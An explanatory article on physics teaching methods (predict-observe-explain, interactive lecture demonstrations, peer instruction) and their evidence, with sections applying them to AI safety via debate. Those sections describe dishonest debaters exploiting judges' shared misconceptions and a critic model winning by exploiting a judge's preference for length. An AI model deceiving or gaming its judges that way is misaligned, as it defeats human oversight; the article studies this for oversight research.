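# Predict-observe-explain teaching and its possible use in AI debate

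## What is a predict-observe-explain sequence, and what has it to do with AI debate?

Predict-observe-explain (POE) is a teaching sequence in which learners predict the outcome of an experiment and give their reasons, observe what happens, and then explain any gap between the two. Science teachers use it mostly where intuition misleads people, as it often does with collisions. In *Classroom Demonstrations*, Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004) compared several ways of presenting the same seven demonstrations to an introductory physics class at Harvard. In one demonstration, a rubber ball and a putty ball hit a bowling pin. Suppose the balls have equal mass and arrive at equal speed, and only the rubber one bounces back. Before seeing the demonstration, some students had to predict which ball would knock the pin over.

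The rubber ball does. Because it bounces, it delivers up to nearly twice as much momentum to the pin as the putty ball.

Momentum is mass times velocity, with a sign for direction, and in the collision the pin gains whatever momentum the ball loses. The putty ball arrives with momentum *mv* and ends with almost none, so the pin receives about *mv*. The rubber ball also arrives with *mv* but bounces back at some speed *u*, so the pin receives *mv* + *mu*. In a perfect bounce off a very heavy target, *u* would equal *v* and the total would be 2*mv*, but a real ball comes back a little slower. If each ball weighs 100 grams and arrives at 5 metres per second, and the rubber ball returns at 4, the pin receives 0.9 kg·m/s from the rubber ball and 0.5 from the putty. Other physics departments have versions of this demonstration. The University of Maryland swings two balls of equal mass into a wooden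 block. In *Knock-Out*, the instructor releases two identical balls at two blocks, one of which has modelling clay at the point of impact, and only the block without clay falls.

Most students at first think that the ball that stops gives the bigger push, since the other ball is still moving afterwards, according to *Elastic and Inelastic Collisions*, a lesson plan from SERC, Carleton College's science education centre. It sounds reasonable to argue that a ball that stops has handed over all its motion, while a ball that flies back has kept some. In SERC's account, the reply that changes most minds is that the wood must stop the bouncing ball and then push it back. This is a teacher's impression, not a measurement, but it includes both a persuasive case for the wrong answer and a short rebuttal.

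### Misconception, commitment, prediction failure

The belief about the putty ball is a **misconception**, a belief that seems natural, conflicts with the accepted account, and tends to survive ordinary teaching. Someone who is merely ignorant, with no opinion about the pin, will probably accept the answer on hearing it. By contrast, someone with a misconception may hear the answer, or even watch the pin fall, and then forget it or blend it with the old idea, according to the teaching site Science-Education-Research. In another example, from TU Delft's *Predict Explain Observe Explain*, parents as well as students commonly guess that the bigger of two stones will land first.

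**Commitment** means recording a definite answer before learning the outcome. Crouch and colleagues collected answers through an electronic polling system, and in one version of the lesson on paper as well. When teachers ask the whole class what it thinks, one clever student answers and the others commit to nothing. TU Delft calls that practice ineffective and has every student write down a prediction with a reason.

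A **prediction failure** is a mismatch between the outcome a person committed to and the outcome that occurred. *Classroom Demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2006), a set of slides from a talk, reproduces a worksheet that can make the mismatch hard to overlook. A light plank rests on two scales with a metal block in the middle, and both scales read *x*. The instructor then moves the block directly over the right-hand scale. Students write down what they think the scales will read and why, then record what they see (2*x* on the right, nothing on the left). Finally, they tick whether the two agree completely, mostly, somewhat or not at all, so a student who ticks "not at all" has a written record of the failure.

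Three classroom methods rely on commitment in this way. Richard White and Richard Gunstone developed POE, which *Predict, Observe, Explain (POE)* (Joyce, 2006) describes as a way to uncover each student's predictions and the reasons for them. David Sokoloff and Ronald Thornton developed the interactive lecture demonstration (ILD), in which students write and discuss predictions before the instructor runs the experiment and measures it in front of them. Arizona State University's *Interactive Lecture Demonstrations* specifies that the instructor collects the prediction sheets but does not grade them. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur developed peer instruction, a lecture method in which students answer a conceptual question alone, try to convince their neighbours, and answer again (Crouch and Mazur, 2001, *Peer Instruction*).

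### How AI debate works

Developers train AI systems partly by having people, or models standing in for people, judge which answers are good. Training then makes answers of that kind more likely. This works only as long as the judge can tell which answers are good. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. This problem is usually called scalable oversight, and it gets worse as systems improve. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect that once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks, people may struggle to judge them efficiently.

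*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes AI debate as a game. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement brings up a fact the judge had not thought of, and the exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow this one line of dispute to its end, without knowing everything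 about Alaska and Bali.

The judge knows less than the debaters by design, because the method is meant for AI systems that have become more capable than their supervisors. Few systems had done so when Irving and colleagues wrote, so they created the gap artificially by giving the debaters information that they hid from the judge. More recent work can rely on a real difference in ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated specialised scientific and technological topics in front of people with no expertise in them.

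Training then rewards whichever debater the judge believes. Developers rely on the judge because they have no answer key. If they had one, they could train on it directly and skip the debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model does the judging. One debater solves a mathematics problem, the other criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The calculation doesn't include whether the solution is correct, so training favours the truth only if true claims are easier to defend. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on this assumption, claiming that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right,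 honest debaters win more often and training pushes both sides towards honesty.

In the original design, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that they can count how often the correct answer wins. The **honest debater** argues for the correct answer and the **dishonest debater** for an incorrect one.

There is a mathematical reason to think a weak judge might be enough. Say Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a billion, which no judge could count by hand. She states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half, Bob names the wrong quarter, and so on. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

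Irving and colleagues generalise this by treating the judge as a fast algorithm *H* that returns 1 or 0. In a debate of two statements on a question *q*, Alice wins if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, meaning she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result depends on the judge getting the last step right, which is a safe assumption in the prime example, but the judge may get that step wrong in the bowling pin example.

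### When the true answer sounds wrong

In a debate about the pin, the dishonest debater says that the putty ball gives up all its motion and the rubber ball plainly does not, which the judge already believes. The honest debater must first dislodge that belief and then establish another, in the same number of words as an opponent who only has to agree with the judge. Irving and colleagues list this problem first among their reasons to worry. They suggest that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, perhaps no argument of Bob's will help, because his argument may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They connect this to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right.

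One of their suggested remedies is a majority vote among several judges, which helps when the judges make different mistakes. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering towards the judge's blind spots, and that a jury can amplify an error its members share. Misconceptions are typically systematic and shared. If most of a physics class backs the putty ball, most juries of lay people will too.

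A 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues showed a small version of the effect. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters, who saw the whole image, chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with random pixels. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on a few digits, and the classifier was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. People also have blind spots. When Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start from a false general belief, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but more than two in five verdicts were still wrong.

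A physics teacher facing the same false belief would have the class write down which ball wins and then throw the balls, rather than rely on argument alone. The question is whether a debater could do the same in minutes, by getting the judge to commit to a prediction and then producing a **checkable result**, an outcome the judge can confirm without trusting either debater, such as a sum, a program run or a quotation compared with its source. The 2018 experiment also used commitment, but it was the debaters who committed, and for a different purpose. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to fix its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not.

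The demonstration itself may take only minutes. In the study by Crouch and colleagues, a demonstration with a prediction beforehand took 13 minutes on average, including the explanation. But the class met every week, under instructors it had reason to trust. Trust matters even with a physical experiment, because whoever prepares the apparatus can choose the result. SERC mentions, for example, that freezing the bouncing and non-bouncing balls reverses their behaviour. Students assume the teacher has not done this. A doubtful class can ask for a repeat, and TU Delft recommends repeating the experiment until everyone agrees on what they saw.

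A debater has none of this. The judge knows that one of the two sides may be lying, and the opponent can call the test irrelevant, dispute the set-up or propose a different test. Debaters also have little space. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words or fewer because, in early runs without a cap, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A debater's demonstration would have to fit within similar limits.

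A debater's job is easier than a teacher's in one respect, because the judge only has to reach the right verdict once and doesn't need to remember the physics afterwards. Crouch and colleagues tested students at the end of the semester, asking them to explain each outcome, and accepted only complete and fully correct explanations. Classroom results on understanding therefore measure something harder than a debater needs to achieve. Mistakes do more harm in a debate, though. TU Delft advises teachers never to grade predictions, so that students feel safe being wrong, and a wrong prediction in class does no harm. During training, a judge's wrong verdict rewards the dishonest debater and makes it slightly more likely to use the same argument again.

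## How do the three classroom methods work, step by step?

### Predict-observe-explain

Researchers first used POE to find out what students think, and it later became a teaching method. White and Gunstone made it widely known, but Kearney, in *Classroom Use of Multimedia-supported Predict–Observe–Explain Physics Tasks*, traces it to the University of Pittsburgh, where Champagne, Klopfer and Anderson published it in 1980 as DOE (demonstration, observation and explanation). POE has the structure of a scientific investigation, in which someone states a hypothesis, gives reasons for it, gathers data and discusses the result.

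In the first week of the 1980 lecture year, Gunstone and White investigated what 468 first-year physics students at Monash University in Australia knew about gravity. *Understanding of gravity* (1981) points out that university teaching had not yet had time to affect the students, so their answers showed what they had brought from school. They knew a lot of physics but did not relate it to the everyday world. Such a student might recite a law of motion correctly and still expect the bigger of two stones to land first. White and Gunstone later included POE in *Probing Understanding* (1992), a book of techniques that teachers of any subject can use to learn what a class has understood. Its other techniques include concept maps, interviews, drawings and word association.

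**Predict.** Joyce wants students to give reasons for their predictions because the reasons give the teacher some idea of each student's theory, which can guide later lessons. For example, two students may both write that the stones will land together, one because she knows that falling objects accelerate equally when air hardly matters, the other because he suspects a trick question. Written reasons also make for a better discussion, since the teacher can call on anybody instead of waiting for volunteers. TU Delft has the teacher collect the arguments for all three possible answers (large stone first, small stone first, both together) so that students notice that people who disagree with them also have sensible-sounding reasons.

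**Observe.** The teacher drops the stones onto a table or a plank, and the class listens for the impact. Before anyone speaks, each student writes down what happened. According to TU Delft, students otherwise adjust their observations as soon as the discussion starts, which blurs real differences in what they noticed. For example, a student who expected the large stone to land first could easily persuade himself that it landed slightly earlier.

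**Explain.** Joyce has students revise or add to their original explanation in writing to account for what they saw, and the class discusses the explanations only afterwards. TU Delft has students talk in pairs and then as a class, after which the complete explanation goes on the board. It then adds a round with a sheet of paper. The sheet drifts down slowly when dropped flat and falls much faster when crumpled into a ball. When laid on top of a book, it falls with the book, which pushes the air out of its way. The class has just concluded that size doesn't affect how things fall, and students now have to work out when air does.

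In *Classroom Use*, Kearney gave POE tasks to two Sydney classes, one of 18 girls and one of 26 boys, at the start of their work on mechanics. The tasks used video clips, many showing events that would be hard to stage in a classroom. In one, a ball drops from the top of the mast of a boat moving at constant speed, and students predict whether it will land behind the mast, at its foot or in front of it. (It lands at the foot because it keeps the boat's forward speed as it falls.) Kearney intended the tasks as a diagnostic tool, but the students, working in pairs, also used them to justify their own ideas and question each other's. The conversations were most productive while students were predicting, giving reasons and observing, and Kearney doesn't say the same of the explanation stage.

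That stage also troubled some of the 21 student teachers who built their own tasks in Kearney's *Prospective science teachers as e-learning designers* (2006). One of them filmed a fan blowing on the sail of a toy boat and asked which way the boat would move, then made a second task that was the same except that the boat had no sail. The web template had a separate commitment page, where each group member recorded how strongly they backed the prediction. Some of the student teachers thought this commitment was the crucial part, others chose the reasons, and one chose the observation and explanation. Several wanted the teacher to step in at the end, and one worried that pupils left to themselves would go on "propagating their misbeliefs" within the group. A teacher who only wants to know what the class thinks can stop once the explanations are on paper, but teaching the class something requires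 making sure that somebody reaches the right explanation.

Joyce advises using POE where the result is immediate, which rules out much of biology. Joyce also suggests including some demonstrations that turn out as expected, because students who are surprised every time start looking for the trick. One of the student teachers worked around slow results by using photographs of a national park and asking what the trees would look like three months after a bushfire. The Australian National University's *Predict-Observe-Explain activity* also allows the observation to be a video or a reading. On that broader definition, a judge in an AI debate who predicts what a document says and then opens it has completed an observation step.

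### Interactive lecture demonstrations

Sokoloff and Thornton have used ILDs in introductory physics lectures since 1989. Their method needs only one set of equipment, usually with sensors connected to a computer that plots the measurements as the experiment runs. In *Active Learning with Interactive Lecture Demonstrations*, Sokoloff and Thornton (2017) give the procedure in eight steps:

1. The instructor describes the demonstration and performs it without displaying the results.
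2. Each student writes a prediction on a Prediction Sheet.
3. Students discuss their predictions in small groups.
4. The instructor asks the whole class for its predictions and draws out the common ones.
5. Each student records a final prediction on the sheet, which the instructor will collect.
6. The instructor carries out the demonstration again, this time displaying the results.
7. A few students describe the results and discuss them in the context of the demonstration. Students may also fill in a Results Sheet.
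8. Where it is useful, the class discusses situations that look different but work in the same way.

In the first step, the instructor can show the demonstration without revealing the result because the result is a measurement. Students can watch a cart roll along a track and still not know what its acceleration graph will look like. This would not work with the bowling pin, because anyone who watches the collision also sees the answer. Students commit to a written prediction on their own, then to another after hearing their neighbours' opposing arguments.

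The instructor repeats all eight steps for each short demonstration in a sequence. Sokoloff and Thornton (1997) give examples from kinematics, the description of motion, and from Newton's laws. For example, a sequence might use a 0.5 kg cart with a battery-powered fan that pushes it with a steady force of 0.1 newtons. The cart sits on a low-friction track with a motion sensor at one end, and a computer plots its velocity and acceleration, counting motion away from the sensor as positive. By Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, the fan gives the cart an acceleration of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 metres per second squared.

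In the first demonstration the cart starts from rest and the fan pushes it away from the sensor. Students watch this with the screen blank, then sketch the velocity and acceleration graphs they expect. Many people think a steady push produces a steady speed, as it seems to with a shopping trolley, and would draw the velocity as a flat line. Others might draw the acceleration rising with the speed. After the discussion and the final prediction, the instructor runs the cart again with the screen on. The velocity rises in a straight line, reaching 0.2 metres per second after one second and 0.4 after two, while the acceleration stays at 0.2 metres per second squared.

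In the second demonstration, the instructor changes only the direction of the fan, so that it pushes the cart towards the sensor. The instructor shoves the cart away from the sensor at 0.6 metres per second and catches it before it stops. The measured velocity falls steadily and the acceleration is −0.2, though students may be tempted to draw a positive acceleration because the cart is moving in the positive direction.

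In the third demonstration the instructor lets the cart keep going. Its velocity follows *v* = 0.6 − 0.2*t*, so after three seconds and 0.9 metres it stops for an instant, then heads back. Students have to draw the acceleration at the turning point. It is −0.2 there, as it is everywhere else on the graph, because the fan pushes the whole time. Zero is a tempting answer because the cart isn't moving at that instant, but its velocity is still changing. It goes from +0.02 a tenth of a second before the turn to −0.02 a tenth of a second after it, a change of −0.04 in 0.2 seconds, which is a rate of −0.2. For the eighth step, the instructor can ask about a ball thrown straight up, which has zero velocity at the top of its flight but still accelerates downwards at about 9.8 metres per second squared.

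Each of these experiments tests one idea and builds on the one before. Sokoloff and Thornton say that experiments should do both, and that students must trust the apparatus. They think many favourite lecture demonstrations are too complex to teach much, but that instructors could break them into smaller pieces. Some experiments need no sensors. In a sequence on lenses, two small light bulbs serve as the object, and students predict what will happen to the image when the instructor covers half of the lens. The whole image remains but is dimmer, because light from each bulb still gets through the other half. Covering half of the object removes half of the image.

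Kearney describes a study by Russell, Lucas and McRobbie (1999) whose method falls between POE and the ILD. Pairs of Grade 11 students predicted the shapes of motion graphs, produced the real graphs with motion sensors, and explained any differences. In an ILD, most of the explanation also has to come from the students. Sokoloff and Thornton warn instructors that switching to a lecture once the results are on the screen "won't work". They also advise against dwelling on small details of the results or the equipment, because students then lose sight of the concept.

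### Peer instruction

Mazur introduced peer instruction at Harvard in 1991. He and his colleagues require students to read the material before class, which frees lecture time for questions. The class alternates between short presentations, each on one central point, and conceptual questions about that point. These questions, which he calls ConcepTests, are usually multiple-choice. Crouch and Mazur recommend basing the wrong options on real student misunderstandings, such as those found in old exam scripts.

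Students answer alone for one or two minutes, then give each other their reasons for two to four minutes while the instructor walks around and listens. After the second vote, the instructor explains the answer and moves on to the next topic. Crouch and Mazur found that the method of polling made little difference. They used scanning forms and a show of hands in 1991 and an electronic network afterwards, which they valued mainly because it recorded the data and kept the answers anonymous. Peer instruction and ILDs both give students a small amount of credit for taking part, whether or not their answers are right. For ILDs, Sokoloff and Thornton offer one point out of the course's 100.

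Discussion works best when the first vote is split. Crouch and Mazur recommend questions that 35% to 70% of students answer correctly on their own, and found the greatest improvement when about half did. Below 35%, the question may be ambiguous, or too few students may understand the concept to discuss it productively without the instructor's help. Above 70%, discussion adds little.

Simple arithmetic suggests why discussion works best when the share of correct answers is in the middle range. Suppose a question has two options, a share *p* of the class answers correctly, and students pair up at random. The chance that a pair disagrees is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when half the class is right, 46% when 35% are right and 42% when 70% are right. When only 15% are right, it drops to about 26%, so roughly three pairs in four agree from the start, nearly all on the wrong answer. Real discussions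 are less tidy, and students can get further together than either would alone. In the six university classes described in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, accuracy rose after discussion by more than the students' individual performance would predict.

Peer instruction often has no observation step. James Madison University's *Using Peer Instruction for Effective Active Learning* (2018) lists demonstrations, reading quizzes and short activities among the things peer instruction courses use, but the distinctive feature is the ConcepTest. So a student who has voted for the putty ball may never see the pin fall. A neighbour's argument could change her mind, as could the instructor's explanation after the second vote. Peer instruction can therefore work in subjects with nothing to demonstrate, and James Madison University reports that teachers have used it in philosophy.

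It is also the classroom method closest to AI debate, in which the judge has to rely mainly on the arguments. The main difference is that students normally believe the answer they argue for, whereas an experimenter may have assigned a debater the wrong answer.

### Elicit, confront, resolve

Lillian McDermott, who led the Physics Education Group at the University of Washington, described a general strategy that helps to compare the three methods in her 2001 Oersted Medal lecture, which McDermott and Shaffer (2016) reprinted in *Research as a guide for curriculum development*. The teacher creates a situation that exposes a common error (elicit), helps students to recognise the resulting inconsistency (confront), and then requires them to go through the reasoning that removes it (resolve).

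One of her group's questions about electric circuits illustrates the stages. Three circuits have identical bulbs and identical ideal batteries. Bulb A is alone in its circuit, B and C are in series (one after the other on a single loop), and D and E are in parallel (each on its own branch). Students rank the bulbs by brightness. A, D and E are equally bright because each has the full voltage of its battery across it. B and C are equally bright but dimmer than the others because they share the voltage.

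Only about 15% of more than 1,000 introductory students gave this ranking, and the results were essentially the same before and after ordinary teaching. Of about 55 graduate teaching assistants, 70% gave it. McDermott's group found two widespread mistaken beliefs behind the wrong answers. One is that a circuit uses up current, so C, which is further along, should be dimmer than B. The other is that a battery always supplies the same current, so D and E, which share it, should be dimmer than A.

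Asking students to rank the bulbs and give their reasons elicits the belief. Connecting the bulbs would confront it, since students would see that C is as bright as B. Resolving it takes longer, because students need a model of the circuit that accounts for all five bulbs. McDermott says that warning students about an error does not prevent it, and that correcting the answer is useless when the reasoning behind it is faulty. One encounter is seldom enough, so she adds practice in which students apply, reflect on and generalise the idea.

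She also cautions that frequent talk of "misconceptions" has trivialised the problem, as if teachers only had to find wrong beliefs and remove them one by one. She thinks misconceptions are often symptoms of a deeper confusion. In the bulb example, a student who has learned only that C is as bright as B still can't work out how bright D and E are.

POE fits the scheme closely. The written prediction and its reason elicit the belief, the observation confronts it, and the explanation should resolve it. Kearney's student teachers noticed that the last stage is the weak point, because a student can see that a prediction was wrong without being able to say why. Some of these teachers doubted that younger children could explain the result at all, and suggested that pupils might instead write down the questions the task had raised.

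An ILD elicits the students' belief twice, before and after the discussion, and confronts it with the live graph. Students resolve it in stages, as they give their own account of the results, compare them with other situations and work through the next demonstration. In the fan-cart example, a student who gets the first graph wrong can apply what she learned to the second, which is roughly the repeated practice McDermott asks for.

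In peer instruction, the first vote elicits the student's belief, and a neighbour who disagrees confronts it. This confrontation is weaker than seeing a graph or a lit bulb, because the student can decide that the neighbour is mistaken. If the neighbours share the misconception, it may not happen at all. Only 15% answered McDermott's circuit question correctly, well below the range that Crouch and Mazur recommend for discussion. The students partly resolve the conflict themselves, and the instructor explains the answer at the end of every cycle. Sokoloff and Thornton would rather have students do the explaining. McDermott's tutorials go further. Their instructors ask questions that lead groups of three or four students through the reasoning, and don't lecture or give answers.

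The methods differ in the time they take as well as in procedure. At Harvard, demonstrations with predictions took an average of 13 minutes each. Kearney's pairs of students completed sixteen short video tasks in two lessons. Sokoloff and Thornton allow about 15 minutes for a sample of an ILD, and their lens sequence takes one lecture. Crouch and Mazur spend a third to half of class time on ConcepTests, though other instructors use just one per class.

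| Method | Who sees the prediction | Are reasons required? | What supplies the correction | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POE | The teacher, and classmates if the class discusses predictions | Yes, in writing | The observed outcome, then an explanation | About 13 minutes for a lecture demonstration, less for a short video task |
| ILD | Neighbours, then the instructor, who collects the sheets | Yes, aloud in the small group | The measured result, which students then discuss | About 15 minutes for a sample, a lecture for a full sequence |
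| Peer instruction | The instructor, usually as a class tally, and neighbours during discussion | Yes, aloud to neighbours | Neighbours' arguments, then the instructor's explanation | Three to six minutes per question, plus the explanation |

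## How much more do students learn when they predict first?

### The Harvard experiment

Crouch and colleagues used the bowling pin and six other demonstrations to measure how much predicting first adds to learning. Their 133 students were premedical students taking introductory physics. They attended lectures and met weekly in sections of 15 to 20, where they worked in small groups under a teaching assistant. One week's demonstration used the plank on two scales. In another, two balls raced along tracks that had the same start and finish, but one track dipped lower in the middle.

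The experiment had four conditions. In the *observe* condition, students watched the demonstration and heard the instructor's explanation. In the *predict* condition, they first had a few minutes to choose an outcome from a list, without talking to each other. In the *discuss* condition, they wrote a prediction in their own words, watched the demonstration, compared the result with their prediction on a worksheet, and discussed it in small groups before the instructor explained. The control sections saw no demonstration. The sections rotated through the conditions from week to week, so an unusually strong section would not stay in one condition for long.

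At the end of the semester, students took a written test that described the seven situations without mentioning that the class had seen them. They had to say what would happen and why. Of the 133 students, 122 made a genuine effort at every question, which gave 854 answers to grade.

| Condition | Answers | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 297 | 61% | 22% | 0 min |
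| Observe | 220 | 70% | 24% | 11 min |
| Predict | 179 | 77% | 30% | 13 min |
| Discuss | 158 | 82% | 32% | 21 min |

Crouch and colleagues divide each condition's improvement over the control group by the control group's rate. For outcomes, observing gives (70 − 61)/61 = 15%, predicting gives (77 − 61)/61 = 26%, and discussing gives 34%. For explanations, the figures are 9%, 36% and 45%. By this measure, asking for a prediction takes two minutes and nearly doubles the benefit of a demonstration for outcomes and roughly quadruples it for explanations. The worksheet and discussion take another eight minutes and raise the raw rates by only five percentage points for outcomes and two for explanations.

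Predicting did more to teach students what happens than why it happens. It raised correct outcomes by 16 percentage points, from 61% to 77%, and fully correct explanations by 8 points, from 22% to 30%. These gains were 41% of the 39 points that the control group had left to gain on outcomes, and 10% of the 78 points it had left on explanations. Crouch and colleagues also report Cohen's *h*, an effect size for comparing two proportions, which equals 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂. It is 0.35 for outcomes and 0.18 for explanations. Relative to the control group's scores, explanations seem to improve more, by over a third compared with about a quarter for outcomes, but only because the control group gave so few correct explanations.

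The plank question illustrates the difference. With a 20-newton block in the middle of the plank, each scale reads 10. Students had to work out the readings with the block directly over the right-hand scale (20 on the right, 0 on the left) and halfway between there and the middle (15 on the right, 5 on the left). According to Crouch and colleagues, 24% of students gave these numbers and explained them with torque, the turning effect of a force. Another 38% gave the same numbers by simple proportion. When the block is a distance *d* from the left-hand scale on a plank of length *L*, the right-hand scale carries 20*d*/*L* newtons. This proportion holds because the turning effects around the left-hand scale have to balance, which the second group left out. Both groups would have picked the right answer as judges in a debate about the readings.

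### Predicting compared with just watching

Crouch and colleagues report p-values only for comparisons with students who saw no demonstration. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition really made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) Predicting first clearly improved outcomes (p < 0.001), and its improvement in explanations was just significant (p = 0.04). Watching without predicting also improved outcomes (p = 0.03) but made no detectable difference to explanations (p = 0.64). Pamela Kraus similarly found in her 1997 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington that seeing a demonstration made students somewhat better at predicting its outcome but no better at understanding the concept.

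However, a teacher who will show the demonstration anyway wants to know whether students learn more when they predict first than when they only watch. The same kind of test on these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.12 for outcomes (77% for predicting against 70% for watching) and 0.18 for explanations (30% against 24%). Neither difference is significant, so the experiment on its own does not rule out chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test treats the 854 answers as independent even though each student gave seven of them.

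Most of the predictions made in class were wrong, with 26% right in the predict condition and 41% in the discuss condition. Crouch and colleagues suggest that students in the discuss condition may have thought harder because they had to write their own answer, or that the plausible wrong answers on the list misled students in the predict condition. By the end of the semester, students gave the right outcome 61% of the time even for demonstrations they had not seen. The rest of the course had presumably taught them much of the physics by then, so the demonstrations should not get credit for the whole rise from 26% to 77% in the predict condition.

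The design has two other weaknesses. First, Crouch and colleagues counted students who missed a section as part of that week's control group. The control group has 297 answers, but would have about 214 if the four conditions had been equally common, so absentees probably supplied many of the extra ones. Students who skip class may be weaker, which would make every demonstration look better than it was. Crouch and colleagues checked for this by comparing final course grades, which averaged 70.2% for the control answers and 71.6% for the others. The difference was not significant, so the bias is probably small, and it doesn't affect the comparison between predicting and watching.

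Second, the test situations were identical to the demonstrations. A student who remembered that the rubber ball knocked the pin over could get the outcome right without understanding momentum. This is a concern for teachers, who want students to be able to handle new situations.

### Better demonstrations and longer sequences

Because many traditional demonstrations do not target a particular misconception, Crouch and colleagues ran a follow-up that included three demonstrations from the ILD materials that do. Students gave the correct outcome in 46% of answers without a demonstration, 61% after watching one, 74% when they predicted the result first, and 87% when they also reflected on the result and discussed it. For correct explanations, the corresponding figures were 36%, 42%, 58% and 67%.

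With these demonstrations, predicting improved explanations by 22 points over no demonstration, almost as much as the 28-point improvement in outcomes. The weak effect on understanding in the first study may therefore have been due more to the demonstrations than to predicting. The groups were small, with only 41 answers in the observe condition and 31 in the predict condition, and the differences between predicting and watching are again not significant on their own. But all four such comparisons across the two studies favour predicting.

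Other physics teachers kept the prediction but changed the activities around it. In *Use of in-class physics demonstrations in highly interactive format*, Manivannan and Meltzer start by dropping a dime and a quarter and asking which will land first. They then ask seven more questions, each with its own prediction and demonstration. Students compare a dime with a sheet of paper, then with a crumpled sheet, and later an empty coffee filter with a loaded one, among other pairs. The last demonstration drops a dime and a piece of paper in a chamber with the air pumped out.

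Manivannan taught the same kind of course five times. In three of the classes students made simple predictions about falling objects, and in the other two they went through the full sequence of linked questions. He then compared their answers to a test question about two metal balls of the same size, one twice as heavy as the other, dropped from a roof. In the three classes with simple predictions, 78% to 85% chose the right answer at the end of the course. In the two classes with the full sequence, all 31 students in one class chose it (up from 65% at the start), as did 91% of the 22 students in the other (up from 36%). Manivannan and Meltzer call the data limited and inconclusive, and two small classes are weak evidence. But all five classes made predictions, so prediction alone can't explain the difference. The most obvious explanation is the linked questions, though the sequence also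 took several minutes longer.

Kestin and colleagues tested the observation step on its own in *Comparing the effectiveness of online versus live lecture demonstrations* (2020), a randomized comparison of live demonstrations and online videos. Louis Deslauriers, one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Online demos can be as effective as classroom teaching* (2020) that videos can teach equally well or "possibly even more" effectively. Students therefore don't seem to need to be in the room with the apparatus, which is encouraging for any setting where the audience can only see a recording, provided they trust whoever made it.

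### Interactive lecture demonstrations and normalized gain

Researchers usually measure the effect of ILDs with **normalized gain**, the improvement from pretest to posttest as a share of the improvement that was possible. Hake, in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students in total. The formula is

⟨*g*⟩ = (posttest − pretest) / (100 − pretest),

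where both scores are class averages in percent. A class that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the distance to a perfect score, so its gain is 0.5, or 50%. A class that goes from 70% to 85% has the same gain, although it improved by half as many points. This lets researchers compare classes that start at different levels. (The measure that Crouch and colleagues used for the Harvard demonstrations is different, because it divides by the control group's score instead of by the room for improvement.) In Hake's survey, the typical gain was 0.23 for traditional courses and 0.48 for courses that used interactive methods.

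Mechanics studies often use the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE), whose wrong options match common-sense beliefs about motion. Sokoloff and Thornton report that general physics students at the University of Oregon had a normalized gain of 8% before the university introduced active learning, and 74% after ILDs. They also report gains of up to 90% at Tufts University and 40% to 70% among other instructors who adopted the method. On an optics question that asks students to continue four rays of light through a lens to the screen, they report that 33% answered correctly after traditional teaching and 76% after one lecture of ILDs, a normalized gain of (76 − 33)/(100 − 33) = 64%.

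These effects are very large, but there are reasons for caution. Sokoloff and Thornton developed both the teaching method and the FMCE. The test covers the ideas their demonstrations target, such as an object's acceleration at the moment it turns round, so a class that has just worked through the fan-cart sequence is well prepared for it. Sokoloff and Thornton also know how to run an ILD better than most instructors do.

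Results from other universities are lower. Physics lecturers in Sydney used ILDs in two projects. The first ran from 1999 to 2001 with students who had completed senior high school physics. Those without ILDs had gains of 13% to 16%, and those with ILDs had gains of 31% to 50%. The second ran from 2007 to 2009 with students who had not taken senior high school physics, and their gains were 28% to 42%. It had no comparison group because the first project had gone well and the lecturers thought it would be unethical to withhold ILDs from anyone. They were pleased with the improvement but pointed out that it was far below the 80% that advocates had claimed.

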